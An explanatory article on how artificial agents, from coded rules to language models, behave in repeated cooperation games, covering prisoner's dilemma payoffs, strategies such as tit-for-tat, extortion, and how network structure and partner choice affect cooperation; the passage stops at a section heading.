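# How artificial agents treat partners in repeated cooperation games, and how networks change the result

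## The repeated dilemma and the strategies an agent can play

In a repeated cooperation game, players meet more than once, and each time they can either give up some of their own payoff to help the other or not. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied these games since the 1950s to find out how cooperation can last among self-interested parties. Computer programs have played them since the late 1970s. The early programs were short pieces of code, while some of today's are large language models, which read the rules and the history of play as text and reply with a move.

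Suppose a software agent trades work with five others. Each day it checks a batch of records for each of them, and each of them checks a batch in return. An agent can save computing time by skipping a check, and its partner finds out only afterwards. One day, one of the five returns its batch unchecked. The agent can forgive this and check that partner's next batch as carefully as before, retaliate by skipping a batch, or, if the arrangement allows it, leave and look for another partner. The best choice depends on how long the two are likely to keep trading and whether the partner skipped the check by mistake or does so as a rule. It also depends on the network of who trades with whom, since a cheat with many other partners loses less when one leaves.

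### The game

Checking the batch is an act of cooperation: an agent *cooperates* when it pays a cost c so that its partner gains a larger benefit b, and *defects* when it pays nothing. Two agents who make this choice at the same time play a *prisoner's dilemma*. The more general notation names the four payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker) |
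| **Agent defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Most researchers also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, translate between the notations by setting T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. No choice of b and c produces the most common numbers in experiments, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, because R + P always equals T + S in the b-and-c game, and here the sums are 4 and 5. Rules that theorists state in terms of b/c therefore apply only roughly to many experiments.

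The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each member may pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all. Every payment benefits the group but returns less to the payer than it put in. Retaliation is harder to target here, because a member who stops paying to punish a cheat also hurts the other contributors. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* notes that a single player has little control over many others.

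Researchers have put three kinds of artificial agent into these games. A *hand-coded rule* is a program whose author fixed its behaviour in advance. A *learning agent* adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. A *language-model agent* reads a text description of the situation. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave each model the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after any round and the moves so far, then asked for a written rationale and a single letter, C or D. Researchers can tell how a hand-coded rule will behave by reading its code. A learning agent's behaviour depends on the opponents it trained against, and with a language model researchers have only its moves and the reasons it writes down.

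### When repetition makes cooperation pay

Repetition gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate that a single round does not, because its partner's next move can depend on what the agent does now. The strength of that reason depends on the *continuation probability* δ, the chance after each round that the pair plays another.

Take the harshest possible partner, one that cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates with it earns R now, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on:

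R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects now earns T once. The partner never cooperates again, the best reply to a defector is to defect, and so every later round brings P:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the gain from defecting in the current round, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round. Delaying defection does not help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. In the b-and-c game the condition simplifies to δ ≥ c/b, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is δ ≥ 0.5.

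Payne and Alloui-Cros, who tested language models against coded rules, used exactly these payoffs and three different chances of ending:

| Chance of ending each round | δ | Expected total from cooperating | Expected total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.33 |

Cooperation can be worthwhile when the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, but not when the chance is 75%. No strategy can make it worthwhile at 75%, because even permanent defection, the harshest punishment in the game, is too weak to deter a partner from defecting.

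When a partner retaliates less, deterring a cheat requires a longer expected future. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a cheat can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. The cheat gains T − R now and loses R − S in the next round, if there is one. This loss deters cheating only when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds at the usual payoffs. A 25% chance of ending gives δ = 0.75, slightly above this threshold.

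The argument also needs an uncertain end. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, which leaves nothing to lose in the round before, and so on back to the start. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, accordingly give mutual defection as the only equilibrium of a game with a known length. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing its own.)

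A δ above the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because two agents that always defect are in equilibrium at any δ. The derivation also assumes a partner that retaliates, which some opponents may not do. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies, with a randomly chosen probability of ending after each round. Strategies that mostly defect dominated once that probability reached about 0.1, which is a δ of 0.9 and well above the threshold. Presumably too many of the opponents were slow to punish or never did.

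### The response profile

A *strategy* is a rule that determines an agent's next move from what it has seen so far. It may use the whole history, but much of the theory concerns rules that depend only on the previous round. Such a rule gives the probability that the agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes, which are mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting its partner, and mutual defection. These four probabilities are the agent's *response profile*. Together with a first move, they define five classic strategies.

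| Strategy | First move | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grim trigger is the permanent retaliator in the derivation above. The agent doesn't need to remember the original defection, because once it has defected itself, its profile prescribes defection after either outcome that can follow. Generous tit-for-tat overlooks a defection with probability q. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and changes it after a low one (P or S).

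Considering only strategies that remember one round is less restrictive than it seems. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over a one-round player in an indefinitely repeated game, because some one-round strategy would have produced the same scores. The proof covers only a single pair of players. In a population, an opponent's success also depends on how it does against others using its own strategy, and Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that longer memories can matter there.

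Researchers can also use the profile to measure agents whose workings are opaque, because they can calculate the four frequencies from a record of moves. Glynatsi and Knight did this for their entrants. The winner of one sample tournament was a strategy trained by an optimisation program, and it had a profile that no classic strategy has. It cooperated 84% of the time after mutual cooperation, 48% after being exploited, 57% after exploiting and 80% after mutual defection.

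### What one mistake does

A partner that meant to cooperate can appear to have defected because a message went missing or a program misread a reply. Suppose two copies of the same strategy have been cooperating and one of them, A, defects once by accident. The moves below start from the round before the mistake.

| Strategy | A's moves | B's moves | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C D C D C D | C C D C D C | Alternating exploitation |
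| Grim trigger | C D D D D D | C C D D D D | Permanent mutual defection |
| Generous tit-for-tat (B forgives at once) | C D C C C C | C C C C C C | Cooperation |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C D D C C C | C C D C C C | Cooperation |

If two agents always defect, mistakes can't disrupt cooperation because there is none. Either agent can err only by cooperating accidentally, which gives its partner 5 points in that round but doesn't affect later moves.

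If both agents play tit-for-tat, B defects in response to A's mistake, A defects in return, and the two alternate defections until another mistake occurs. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or start mutual defection. Over a very long match with rare errors, the average settles at 2.25, the same as for two players who cooperate or defect at random with equal probability. Grim trigger does worse because a single mistake reduces both copies to 1 point a round.

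Generous tit-for-tat ends the echo as soon as the exploited player forgives. If the probability of forgiving is q, the expected number of retaliations before that is (1 − q)/q, which is two when q is one third and nine when q is one tenth. Payne and Alloui-Cros set q to one tenth. When a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts only ten rounds on average, so it will often end before their version restores cooperation. Win-stay lose-shift recovers without relying on chance. After A defects against a cooperating B, A has earned 5 and keeps defecting, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

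Forgiving strategies lose points when the partner defects deliberately. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, but generous tit-for-tat keeps cooperating in a share q of all rounds. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund set q at 1 − c/b. Above that value, a permanent defector would earn more than a cooperator, because qb would exceed b − c. Win-stay lose-shift does even worse because it tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection, so a permanent defector exploits it every second round. The defector then averages b/2, which is less than the b − c from mutual cooperation only if b > 2c. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector's average and the payoff from mutual cooperation are both 3 points.

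The central difficulty of the repeated dilemma, according to Murase and Baek (2020) in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, is that an agent has to forgive accidents and punish malice without being able to tell them apart. They used a supercomputer to search for deterministic strategies that recover full cooperation with a copy of themselves after rare errors and that no opponent can outscore in the long run. No such strategy exists with one round of memory. With two rounds there are 8 among 65,536, and with three there are about seven trillion, still a tiny fraction of the 18 billion billion possibilities. One of the three-round strategies, CAPRI, punishes a defection from mutual cooperation exactly once and accepts one punishment for its own. Two copies of it are cooperating again two rounds after a mistake. Agents that can remember three rounds therefore have many more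 ways to combine forgiveness with punishment than agents with shorter memories, at least in a game that goes on indefinitely.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and played every program against every other, against a copy of itself and against a random player. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, earned the highest average score. After Axelrod published the results, tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, in which 63 strategies competed in matches of unknown length. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates promptly, readily returns to cooperation, does not try to beat its partner and is simple enough for the partner to understand.

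Tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it cannot outscore its partner in any match. It finishes either level or behind by one unanswered defection, yet it won on its total score across all opponents. In the tournaments reported in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), the strategies that beat the most opponents head to head, including always-defect, had poor total scores.

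The result has held up, with qualifications. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate related strategy by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 turns whether its opponent looks random or hostile, won 31%, so a different draw of random numbers could well have given Axelrod a different winner. With a 1% chance of each move being flipped, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed a good deal, with Borufsen's program in tenth place, ahead of tit-for-tat. In a tournament of 272 strategies without noise, Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the highest of the original entries, and computers had trained most of the strategies above it.

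Much of tit-for-tat's success depended on the other programs in the tournament. Entrants to the second tournament knew the first result, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a large share of these programs would have beaten it in the first tournament. Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that the outcome also depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoff values.

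No later tournament could settle which strategy is best, because the best reply depends on the opponent. The best reply to always-defect is to defect from the first round, while the best reply to grim trigger, if δ is high enough, is to cooperate from the first round. An agent has to make its first move before it has any evidence of which one it has met, so no strategy can be the best reply to both. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments and also found that no strategy did well in every setting. The most useful trait was to cooperate about as often as the rest of the field. They keep Axelrod's advice to reciprocate but drop his warnings against cleverness and against a little envy. A finding that some strategy "wins" therefore depends on the population it played against, including when language models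 are entered against a handful of coded rules.

### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson gave the subject a jolt in 2012 by showing that one player, acting alone, can fix a straight-line relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other does. They named such strategies *zero-determinant*, after a determinant that vanishes in the proof. An *extortionate* one makes the player's gain above P a fixed multiple χ of the partner's:

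(own score − P) = χ × (partner's score − P)

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give an elementary proof, which can be illustrated with an example from Press and Dyson where χ = 3 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round the extortioner computes its own payoff above 1, subtracts three times the partner's payoff above 1, and divides by 26. It then shifts its probability of cooperating by that amount, starting from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected. Mutual cooperation gives a shift of (2 − 6)/26, so it cooperates next with probability 22/26. The other outcomes follow in the same way, and the whole profile is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Over a long match the shifts must average zero, because the frequency of cooperation stays between 0 and 1 and so cannot keep rising or falling. Each shift is proportional to (own gain − 3 × partner's gain), so that quantity must also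 average zero, which means the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times its partner's.

The partner cannot change the ratio. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which yields 1.91 points a round for itself and 3.73 for the extortioner. In Press and Dyson's numerical runs, an agent that adjusts its behaviour only to raise its own score ends up cooperating every time. A partner that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, holding both players to about 1 point a round, in the hope of better terms. This works only if the extortioner notices and can change its strategy; against a fixed program, the partner only loses points. The results in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* are consistent with this. In its experiment, which paired people with computer players, extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long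 and the people knew they faced a machine.

Two extortioners hold each other to P, so extortion does worse as it spreads. In the simulations of Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, it prospered only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring one's opponent matters more than earning a high total. In larger populations, extortioners helped cooperators enter. An extortioner earns the same as an always-defector when the two meet, so extortioners can drift into a population of defectors. Once there, they reward cooperation, which allows cooperators to spread. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen removed extortioners from their simulated populations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

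The strategies that lasted in large populations were *generous* zero-determinant strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones. A generous strategy ensures that either both players get R or it scores less than its partner. Stewart and Plotkin proved that some generous strategies resist replacement by any other strategy, and that in every population of more than two, selection can replace an extortioner with one of them. When Knight and colleagues added zero-determinant strategies to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, a generous one came first and tit-for-tat came fourth. The proofs assume well-mixed populations, in which any agent may meet any other. Under that assumption, the choice between extortion and generosity depends mainly on whether an agent will have to play against copies of itself.

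### Three decisions and the evidence on them

An agent that deals repeatedly with others has to choose its first move towards a stranger, its response to a defection, and, if it can leave, whether to keep the partner. Axelrod-style tournaments test opening moves and retaliation but not leaving, because every entrant must play every other to the end. An agent that follows *out-for-tat* stays with a partner only after both have cooperated, so it never has to retaliate. When neighbours are fixed, in the simplest network theory, cooperation is favoured only if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of partners each agent has.

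The evidence comes from five kinds of study. Mathematical theory gives exact thresholds for agents that follow simple rules. Simulations can follow thousands of coded or learning agents in conditions too complex to solve mathematically, but the results depend on which strategies the modeller includes. In laboratory experiments, people play the same games for money, sometimes with machines, and they may or may not be told which players are machines. Tests of language models are cheap and numerous, but they date quickly. Payne and Alloui-Cros used models such as gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, which their makers have since replaced. Observation of deployed agents comes closest to the case of the unchecked batch but offers the least control, because nobody outside the firms involved sets the payoffs or knows δ.

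## Theory of fixed networks

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies protect cooperation only among agents that recognise a partner and remember what it did. On a *fixed network*, where links stay the same throughout the game, cooperation can survive without memory, even if each agent either always cooperates or always defects. Agents copy successful neighbours, which makes neighbours alike, so cooperators end up next to other cooperators and receive more help than defectors do. Biologists call this effect *network reciprocity*, although agents in the basic models do not respond to how their partners treated them.

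### Clusters on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the founding model in 1992. They placed unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each player played the prisoner's dilemma with its immediate neighbours. After each round, the highest scorer among a site's occupant and its neighbours took over that site. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* credits them with showing that cooperation can emerge on a grid with four or eight neighbours per player. In a well-mixed population, defectors would take over.

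Suppose each player has four neighbours, and a straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A cooperator on the border gives up c for each of its four neighbours and receives b from each of the three that cooperate, so it earns 3b − 4c. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. That defector switches to cooperation if the border cooperator earns more than it does, which requires b > 2c. The border cooperator keeps cooperating if the cooperator behind it, which earns 4b − 4c, earns more than the defector in front, which requires b > 4c/3. The cooperators' block therefore grows when b/c is above 2, stays the same size between 4/3 and 2, and shrinks below 4/3.

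A lone cooperator among defectors earns −4c and disappears at once. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4b, more than anyone else, and all four neighbours copy it. The defectors then earn less because they are next to one another. Nowak and May found that strategies that would not coexist in a well-mixed population can coexist on the grid, sometimes in static patterns and sometimes in chaotically changing ones.

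### The b/c and degree rule

Real copying is less exact than this. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues introduced chance in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) and obtained a rule for networks in general. At each step, a random agent drops its strategy and copies a neighbour's, choosing each neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. Fitness is a fixed baseline plus the payoff from the game. The payoff is small compared with the baseline, a condition known as *weak selection*. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has a greater than 1/N chance of eventually converting the whole population of N agents. The chance would be exactly 1/N if payoffs made no difference.

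The rule is that selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k

where k is the *degree*, the number of partners each agent has. To see where it comes from, imagine a cooperator and a defector competing for the same vacant place. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours. Both competitors receive b from every cooperator among their other k − 1 neighbours, and the vacant place itself contributes equally to both, so it cancels out. What matters is how many more cooperators the cooperator has around it. Under weak selection the answer is one, on average, whatever the value of k. The cooperator's lead is therefore b − kc. Copying creates assortment worth one extra cooperating neighbour, while the cost of cooperating grows with every link.

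Two rings of agents, both with c = 1, illustrate the rule. In the first, each agent has one neighbour on either side (k = 2), and b = 6. In the second, each agent has three neighbours on either side (k = 6), and b = 2. A cooperator gives its neighbours a total of 12 points in both rings, but it gives up 2 points in the first and 6 in the second.

In the first ring, if the defector at the edge of a cluster of cooperators gives up its strategy, the cooperator on one side has earned 6 − 2 = 4 and the defector on the other side has earned 0. If the cooperator at the edge gives up its strategy instead, its cooperating neighbor has earned 10 and its defecting neighbor has earned 6. The cooperator leads by 4 in both cases, so clusters tend to grow. In the second ring, b − kc is 2 − 6 = −4, so the defector leads by 4 on average and clusters tend to shrink.

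Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule for large networks in which every agent has the same degree. In their simulations, it also worked well for random networks with unequal degrees, with k as the average degree, though slightly less well where degrees varied most.

### How strategies spread

The result depends heavily on the *update rule*, the procedure by which one agent's strategy replaces another's. The procedure above is *death-birth* updating. Under *birth-death* updating, an agent is first chosen to reproduce, with better earners more likely to be chosen, and its strategy then replaces that of a random neighbour. Cooperation can spread under death-birth updating but not under birth-death updating. An operator of software agents would be using death-birth updating if it retired a random agent and installed a copy of a neighbour's program, usually a successful neighbour's, and birth-death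 updating if it picked a successful program and copied it over a random neighbour's.

| Update rule | What happens at each step | Selection favours cooperation when |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random agent gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to replace it | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | A successful agent's strategy replaces that of a random neighbour | Never |

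The difference comes from who competes with whom. With birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it. At the edge of a cluster on the first ring, each has one cooperating neighbour, so the defector earns b and the cooperator earns b − 2c. The defector therefore earns 2c more, whatever the value of b. With death-birth updating, the competitors are on opposite sides of the vacant place, and the cooperator benefits from the cluster behind it. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a network where every node has the same number of neighbours, even if the cooperators start in a large cluster.

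Imitation is less favourable to cooperators than death-birth updating because the agent's own strategy also competes for the place. Ohtsuki and colleagues treat the agent as its own neighbour, joined to itself by a loop that counts as two links, so the threshold rises from k to k + 2. The first ring still passes, since 6 is more than 4. Under *pairwise comparison*, another copying rule, an agent looks at one random neighbour and may adopt its strategy, depending on how their payoffs compare. *Direct reciprocity on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007) reports that this rule gives the same results as birth-death updating. Knowing that agents copy more successful neighbours is therefore not enough to tell whether a network helps cooperators.

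### A formula for any network

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold for any network under death-birth updating and weak selection, when agents average their payoffs over their neighbours:

(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

Each tₙ is a meeting time, the expected number of moves until two random walkers on the network meet. One walker starts at an agent chosen with probability proportional to its degree, and the other starts where a random walk of n steps from that agent ends. At each move, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, takes a step along a link. Strategies pass from neighbour to neighbour, so tracing a strategy back to its origin is also a random walk. If two walkers soon meet, the agents they started from probably inherited the same strategy from a recent common source.

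Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with agents two steps away. The numerator, t₂, reflects how often such a competitor is a defector and so avoids the cost that the cooperator pays. The denominator, t₃ − t₁, reflects how much more common cooperators are among the cooperator's neighbours, one step away, than among the competitor's neighbours, which a three-step walk reaches. If t₃ = t₁, the cooperator receives no more help than its competitor, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the threshold is negative and selection can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm others.

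Four agents in a line, A–B–C–D, are enough to try it out. Each meeting time is 1 plus the average of the times that remain after the possible moves. From A and D, for example, either move leaves the walkers two places apart, so their time is one more than that of A and C. Solving the four equations gives:

| Starting points | Expected moves until they meet |
|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | 15/7 |
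| B and C | 23/7 |
| A and C, or B and D | 32/7 |
| A and D | 39/7 |

A one-step walk is equally likely to cross any of the three links, so t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start two thirds of the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = 32/21. The start and end of a three-step walk are joined by an outer link with probability 1/2, joined by the middle link with probability 5/12, and at opposite ends of the network with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is (32/21)/(8/21) = 4, although the average degree is 1.5.

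Small networks are generally unfavourable to cooperation. Of the six connected networks of four agents, selection can favour cooperation only on the line. When all N agents have the same degree k, the formula of Allen and colleagues gives a threshold of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k only when N is much larger than k. Among 20 agents, the threshold is 2.25 for k = 2 but 13.5 for k = 6. When each agent is linked to half the population or more, selection never favours cooperation. This matters because many experiments with artificial agents use only a handful of them.

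Crossing the threshold may also raise a cooperator's chance of taking over only slightly. On a ring of 100 agents with k = 2, b = 6 and c = 1, suppose each point of average payoff raises an agent's fitness by 0.1%. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over then rises from 1% to about 1.1%. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) notes that a lower threshold does not by itself make one network better for cooperation than another.

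Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and every positive threshold was above the average degree. Average degree was only a rough guide, because thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average. The threshold can also be below the average degree on other networks. If many large stars, each a hub with leaves, have all their hubs linked to one another, the threshold is 3/2 and the average degree is 2.

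The strength of links matters as well as their number. On a large network where each agent deals equally with 11 partners, cooperation needs b/c above 11. If pairs of agents instead have half their dealings with each other and spread the rest evenly over ten other partners, the threshold falls to about 3.6. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, express this as an *effective degree*, the number of neighbours an agent has once link strengths are taken into account. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games that change as agents play, using random walks to find the thresholds.

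### Whether hubs help

Santos and Pacheco (2005) argued that cooperation does best on very unequal networks, where most agents have a few links and some, called *hubs*, have many. Santos and colleagues (2006) found that distributing links more unequally favoured cooperation in all the social dilemmas they simulated.

The argument depends on hubs earning more than their neighbours and being widely copied. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a hub has 20 neighbours, of which ten cooperate. Agents elsewhere have at most three links, so they can earn at most 9. The hub earns 30 if it defects and 30 − 20 = 10 if it cooperates. Either way, it earns more than any other agent its neighbours can see, so they copy it. Once all of them have copied it, a defecting hub earns nothing and is easy to displace, while a cooperating hub earns 60 − 20 = 40. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos found a corresponding difference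 between whole populations. Cooperators and defectors can coexist when every agent has the same number of links, but unequal numbers of links turn the dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem, in which the more common strategy tends to take over.

The hub's advantage disappears if agents average their payoffs instead of adding them up. The cooperating hub in the example then starts with 0.5 points per link, and some of its neighbours earn more. A charge for each link has a similar effect. Mutual cooperation yields 2 points per link, so a charge of 2 points leaves the hub with nothing, however many partners it has. An operator that ranks agents by total earnings therefore gives hubs influence they would lose under a ranking by earnings per partner.

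The strength of selection matters too. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* notes that Santos and Pacheco's result came from simulations of strong selection, in which payoffs alone determine fitness. Under weak selection, a single star cannot support cooperation, because any walk with an odd number of steps leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub, so t₃ = t₁. The formula for summed payoffs gives the same result. The random networks that Allen and colleagues tested included highly unequal ones, and none of those had a positive threshold below its average degree. Santos and colleagues also concluded that cooperation on unequal networks with a high average degree requires agents to be able to change their ties. The evidence that hubs help cooperation is therefore good only where links are fairly few and reduce payoffs only slightly, and agents readily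 copy whoever has the highest total payoff.

### When clustering hurts

Lasting neighbours can also reduce cooperation, as in the *snowdrift game*. A drift blocks the road between two drivers, and either can shovel. If anyone clears the road, both gain b. A lone shoveller loses c in effort, while two shovellers lose half of that each. Shovelling is the better choice if the other driver stays in the car, but not if the other shovels. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at (b − c)/(b − c/2), which is two thirds when b = 2c and one third when b = 1.25c.

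Hauert and Doebeli (2004) found that spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game. Copying makes neighbours act alike, but in this game an agent does better when it acts differently from its neighbour.

Whether a network lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on the cost of shovelling and on how strategies spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that birth-death updating and pairwise comparison favour the *risk-dominant* strategy, the one that earns more when half the population plays each. Shovelling is risk-dominant only if b > 1.5c. Under these two update rules, a network should therefore lower cooperation when b = 1.25c and raise it when b = 2c. Death-birth updating and imitation favour cooperators more, because they give extra weight to what two cooperators earn together.

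### Agents that remember, discriminate or never copy

The agents described so far have no memory, play the same move against all their neighbours and change that move only by copying. Many artificial agents differ in all three respects.

Ohtsuki and Nowak kept the copying but had cooperators play tit-for-tat separately with each neighbour. The other agents always defect. The table gives, for three values of the continuation probability δ, the b/c ratio above which a single tit-for-tat agent has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a large population of defectors.

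| δ | Death-birth, k = 3 | Death-birth, k = 10 | Birth-death, k = 3 | Birth-death, k = 10 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 7.21 | 21.25 | 25.55 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 3.25 | 3.73 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

When pairs seldom meet again, cooperation depends mainly on the network, and the update rule makes a very large difference. When δ is 0.9, all the b/c thresholds are between 1.12 and 1.33, and neither the degree nor the update rule matters much. Birth-death updating never favours unconditional cooperators, but it can favour agents with memory. In a well-mixed population, where cooperation depends on reciprocity alone, a rare tit-for-tat agent always does worse than the defectors around it, although its lineage sometimes spreads by chance. On a network with k = 3 and δ = 0.9, selection favours tit-for-tat at every frequency once b/c exceeds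 1.15 with death-birth updating or 1.33 with birth-death updating.

The one exception to the general benefit occurs under birth-death updating, where a sparse network makes it harder for an established population of tit-for-tat players to keep defectors out. When δ = 0.1, the tit-for-tat players need b/c above 14.5 on a network with k = 3, compared with above 10 in a well-mixed population.

Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, gave agents a wider choice of strategies with one-round memory. Combining these strategies with spatial structure raised cooperation across the whole range of two-player games they simulated, and cooperators dominated even in severe prisoner's dilemmas.

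Memory may get worse as the number of partners, k, grows. Ohtsuki and Nowak modelled this with an error rate that rises with k and reaches one wrong move in four at k = 10. With these errors, the death-birth threshold rises from 1.29 at k = 3 to 2.79 at k = 10 and 23.5 at k = 100, even if the game never ends. A program that looks up each partner's last move in a table need not have this problem, but an agent that has to find the relevant moves in a long text might.

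The ability to answer each neighbour separately matters just as much. Suppose an agent has k neighbours, of which m cooperate until it defects on them and the rest always defect. If the agent has to play one move to everybody, cooperating earns it mb − kc in every round, while defecting earns mb once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worthwhile only if

b/c ≥ k / (δm)

With a single reciprocating neighbour, an agent that must treat all its neighbours alike needs b/c ≥ k/δ for cooperation to be worthwhile. This threshold is similar to the degree rule, even though no agent copies another. At the second ring's values, k = 6 and b/c = 2, and with δ = 0.9, at least four of the six neighbours must reciprocate. An agent that can treat each neighbour differently defects against those who don't reciprocate. With each reciprocator it faces only the two-player threshold, b/c ≥ 1/δ, here 1.11, regardless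 of how many neighbours it has. Treating neighbours separately also avoids the harm that retaliation does to bystanders in a public goods game.

If agents never copy their neighbours, network reciprocity in its original form disappears, because nothing makes neighbours alike. Memoryless agents that choose the move with the higher payoff will defect on any network, however few neighbours they have. Any cooperation must then come from agents' expectations about how their neighbours will respond. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* notes that earlier models of reciprocity on social networks still relied on imitation, and it replaces imitation with agents that reciprocate and plan ahead. The network plays a different role in this model. Its permanent links guarantee that neighbours will meet again, and their small number makes it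 feasible to track what each neighbour did, although a hub needs more memory than an agent with one link.

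## Theory of leaving and choosing partners

On a fixed network, an agent whose neighbour defects can retaliate or tolerate it. In other settings, many agents also have *partner choice*, the power to accept, refuse, keep or leave those they play with. Leaving tends to protect the victim better than retaliation does but punish the defector less. An agent that retaliates stays with the defector, and both receive the low payoff P until something separates them. An agent that leaves loses nothing more to that partner and may find a cooperator, but the defector can also move to a new partner, which may not know about the defection.

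According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vanberg and Congleton showed in 1992 that leaving after a partner defects did better than tit-for-tat in tournaments like Axelrod's. A milder form of exit is to sit out and collect a small guaranteed payoff. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) reports that this option leads to almost full cooperation because it gives players a payoff nobody can exploit, a way out of mutual defection and an extra threat against defectors.

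### Out-for-tat and its rivals

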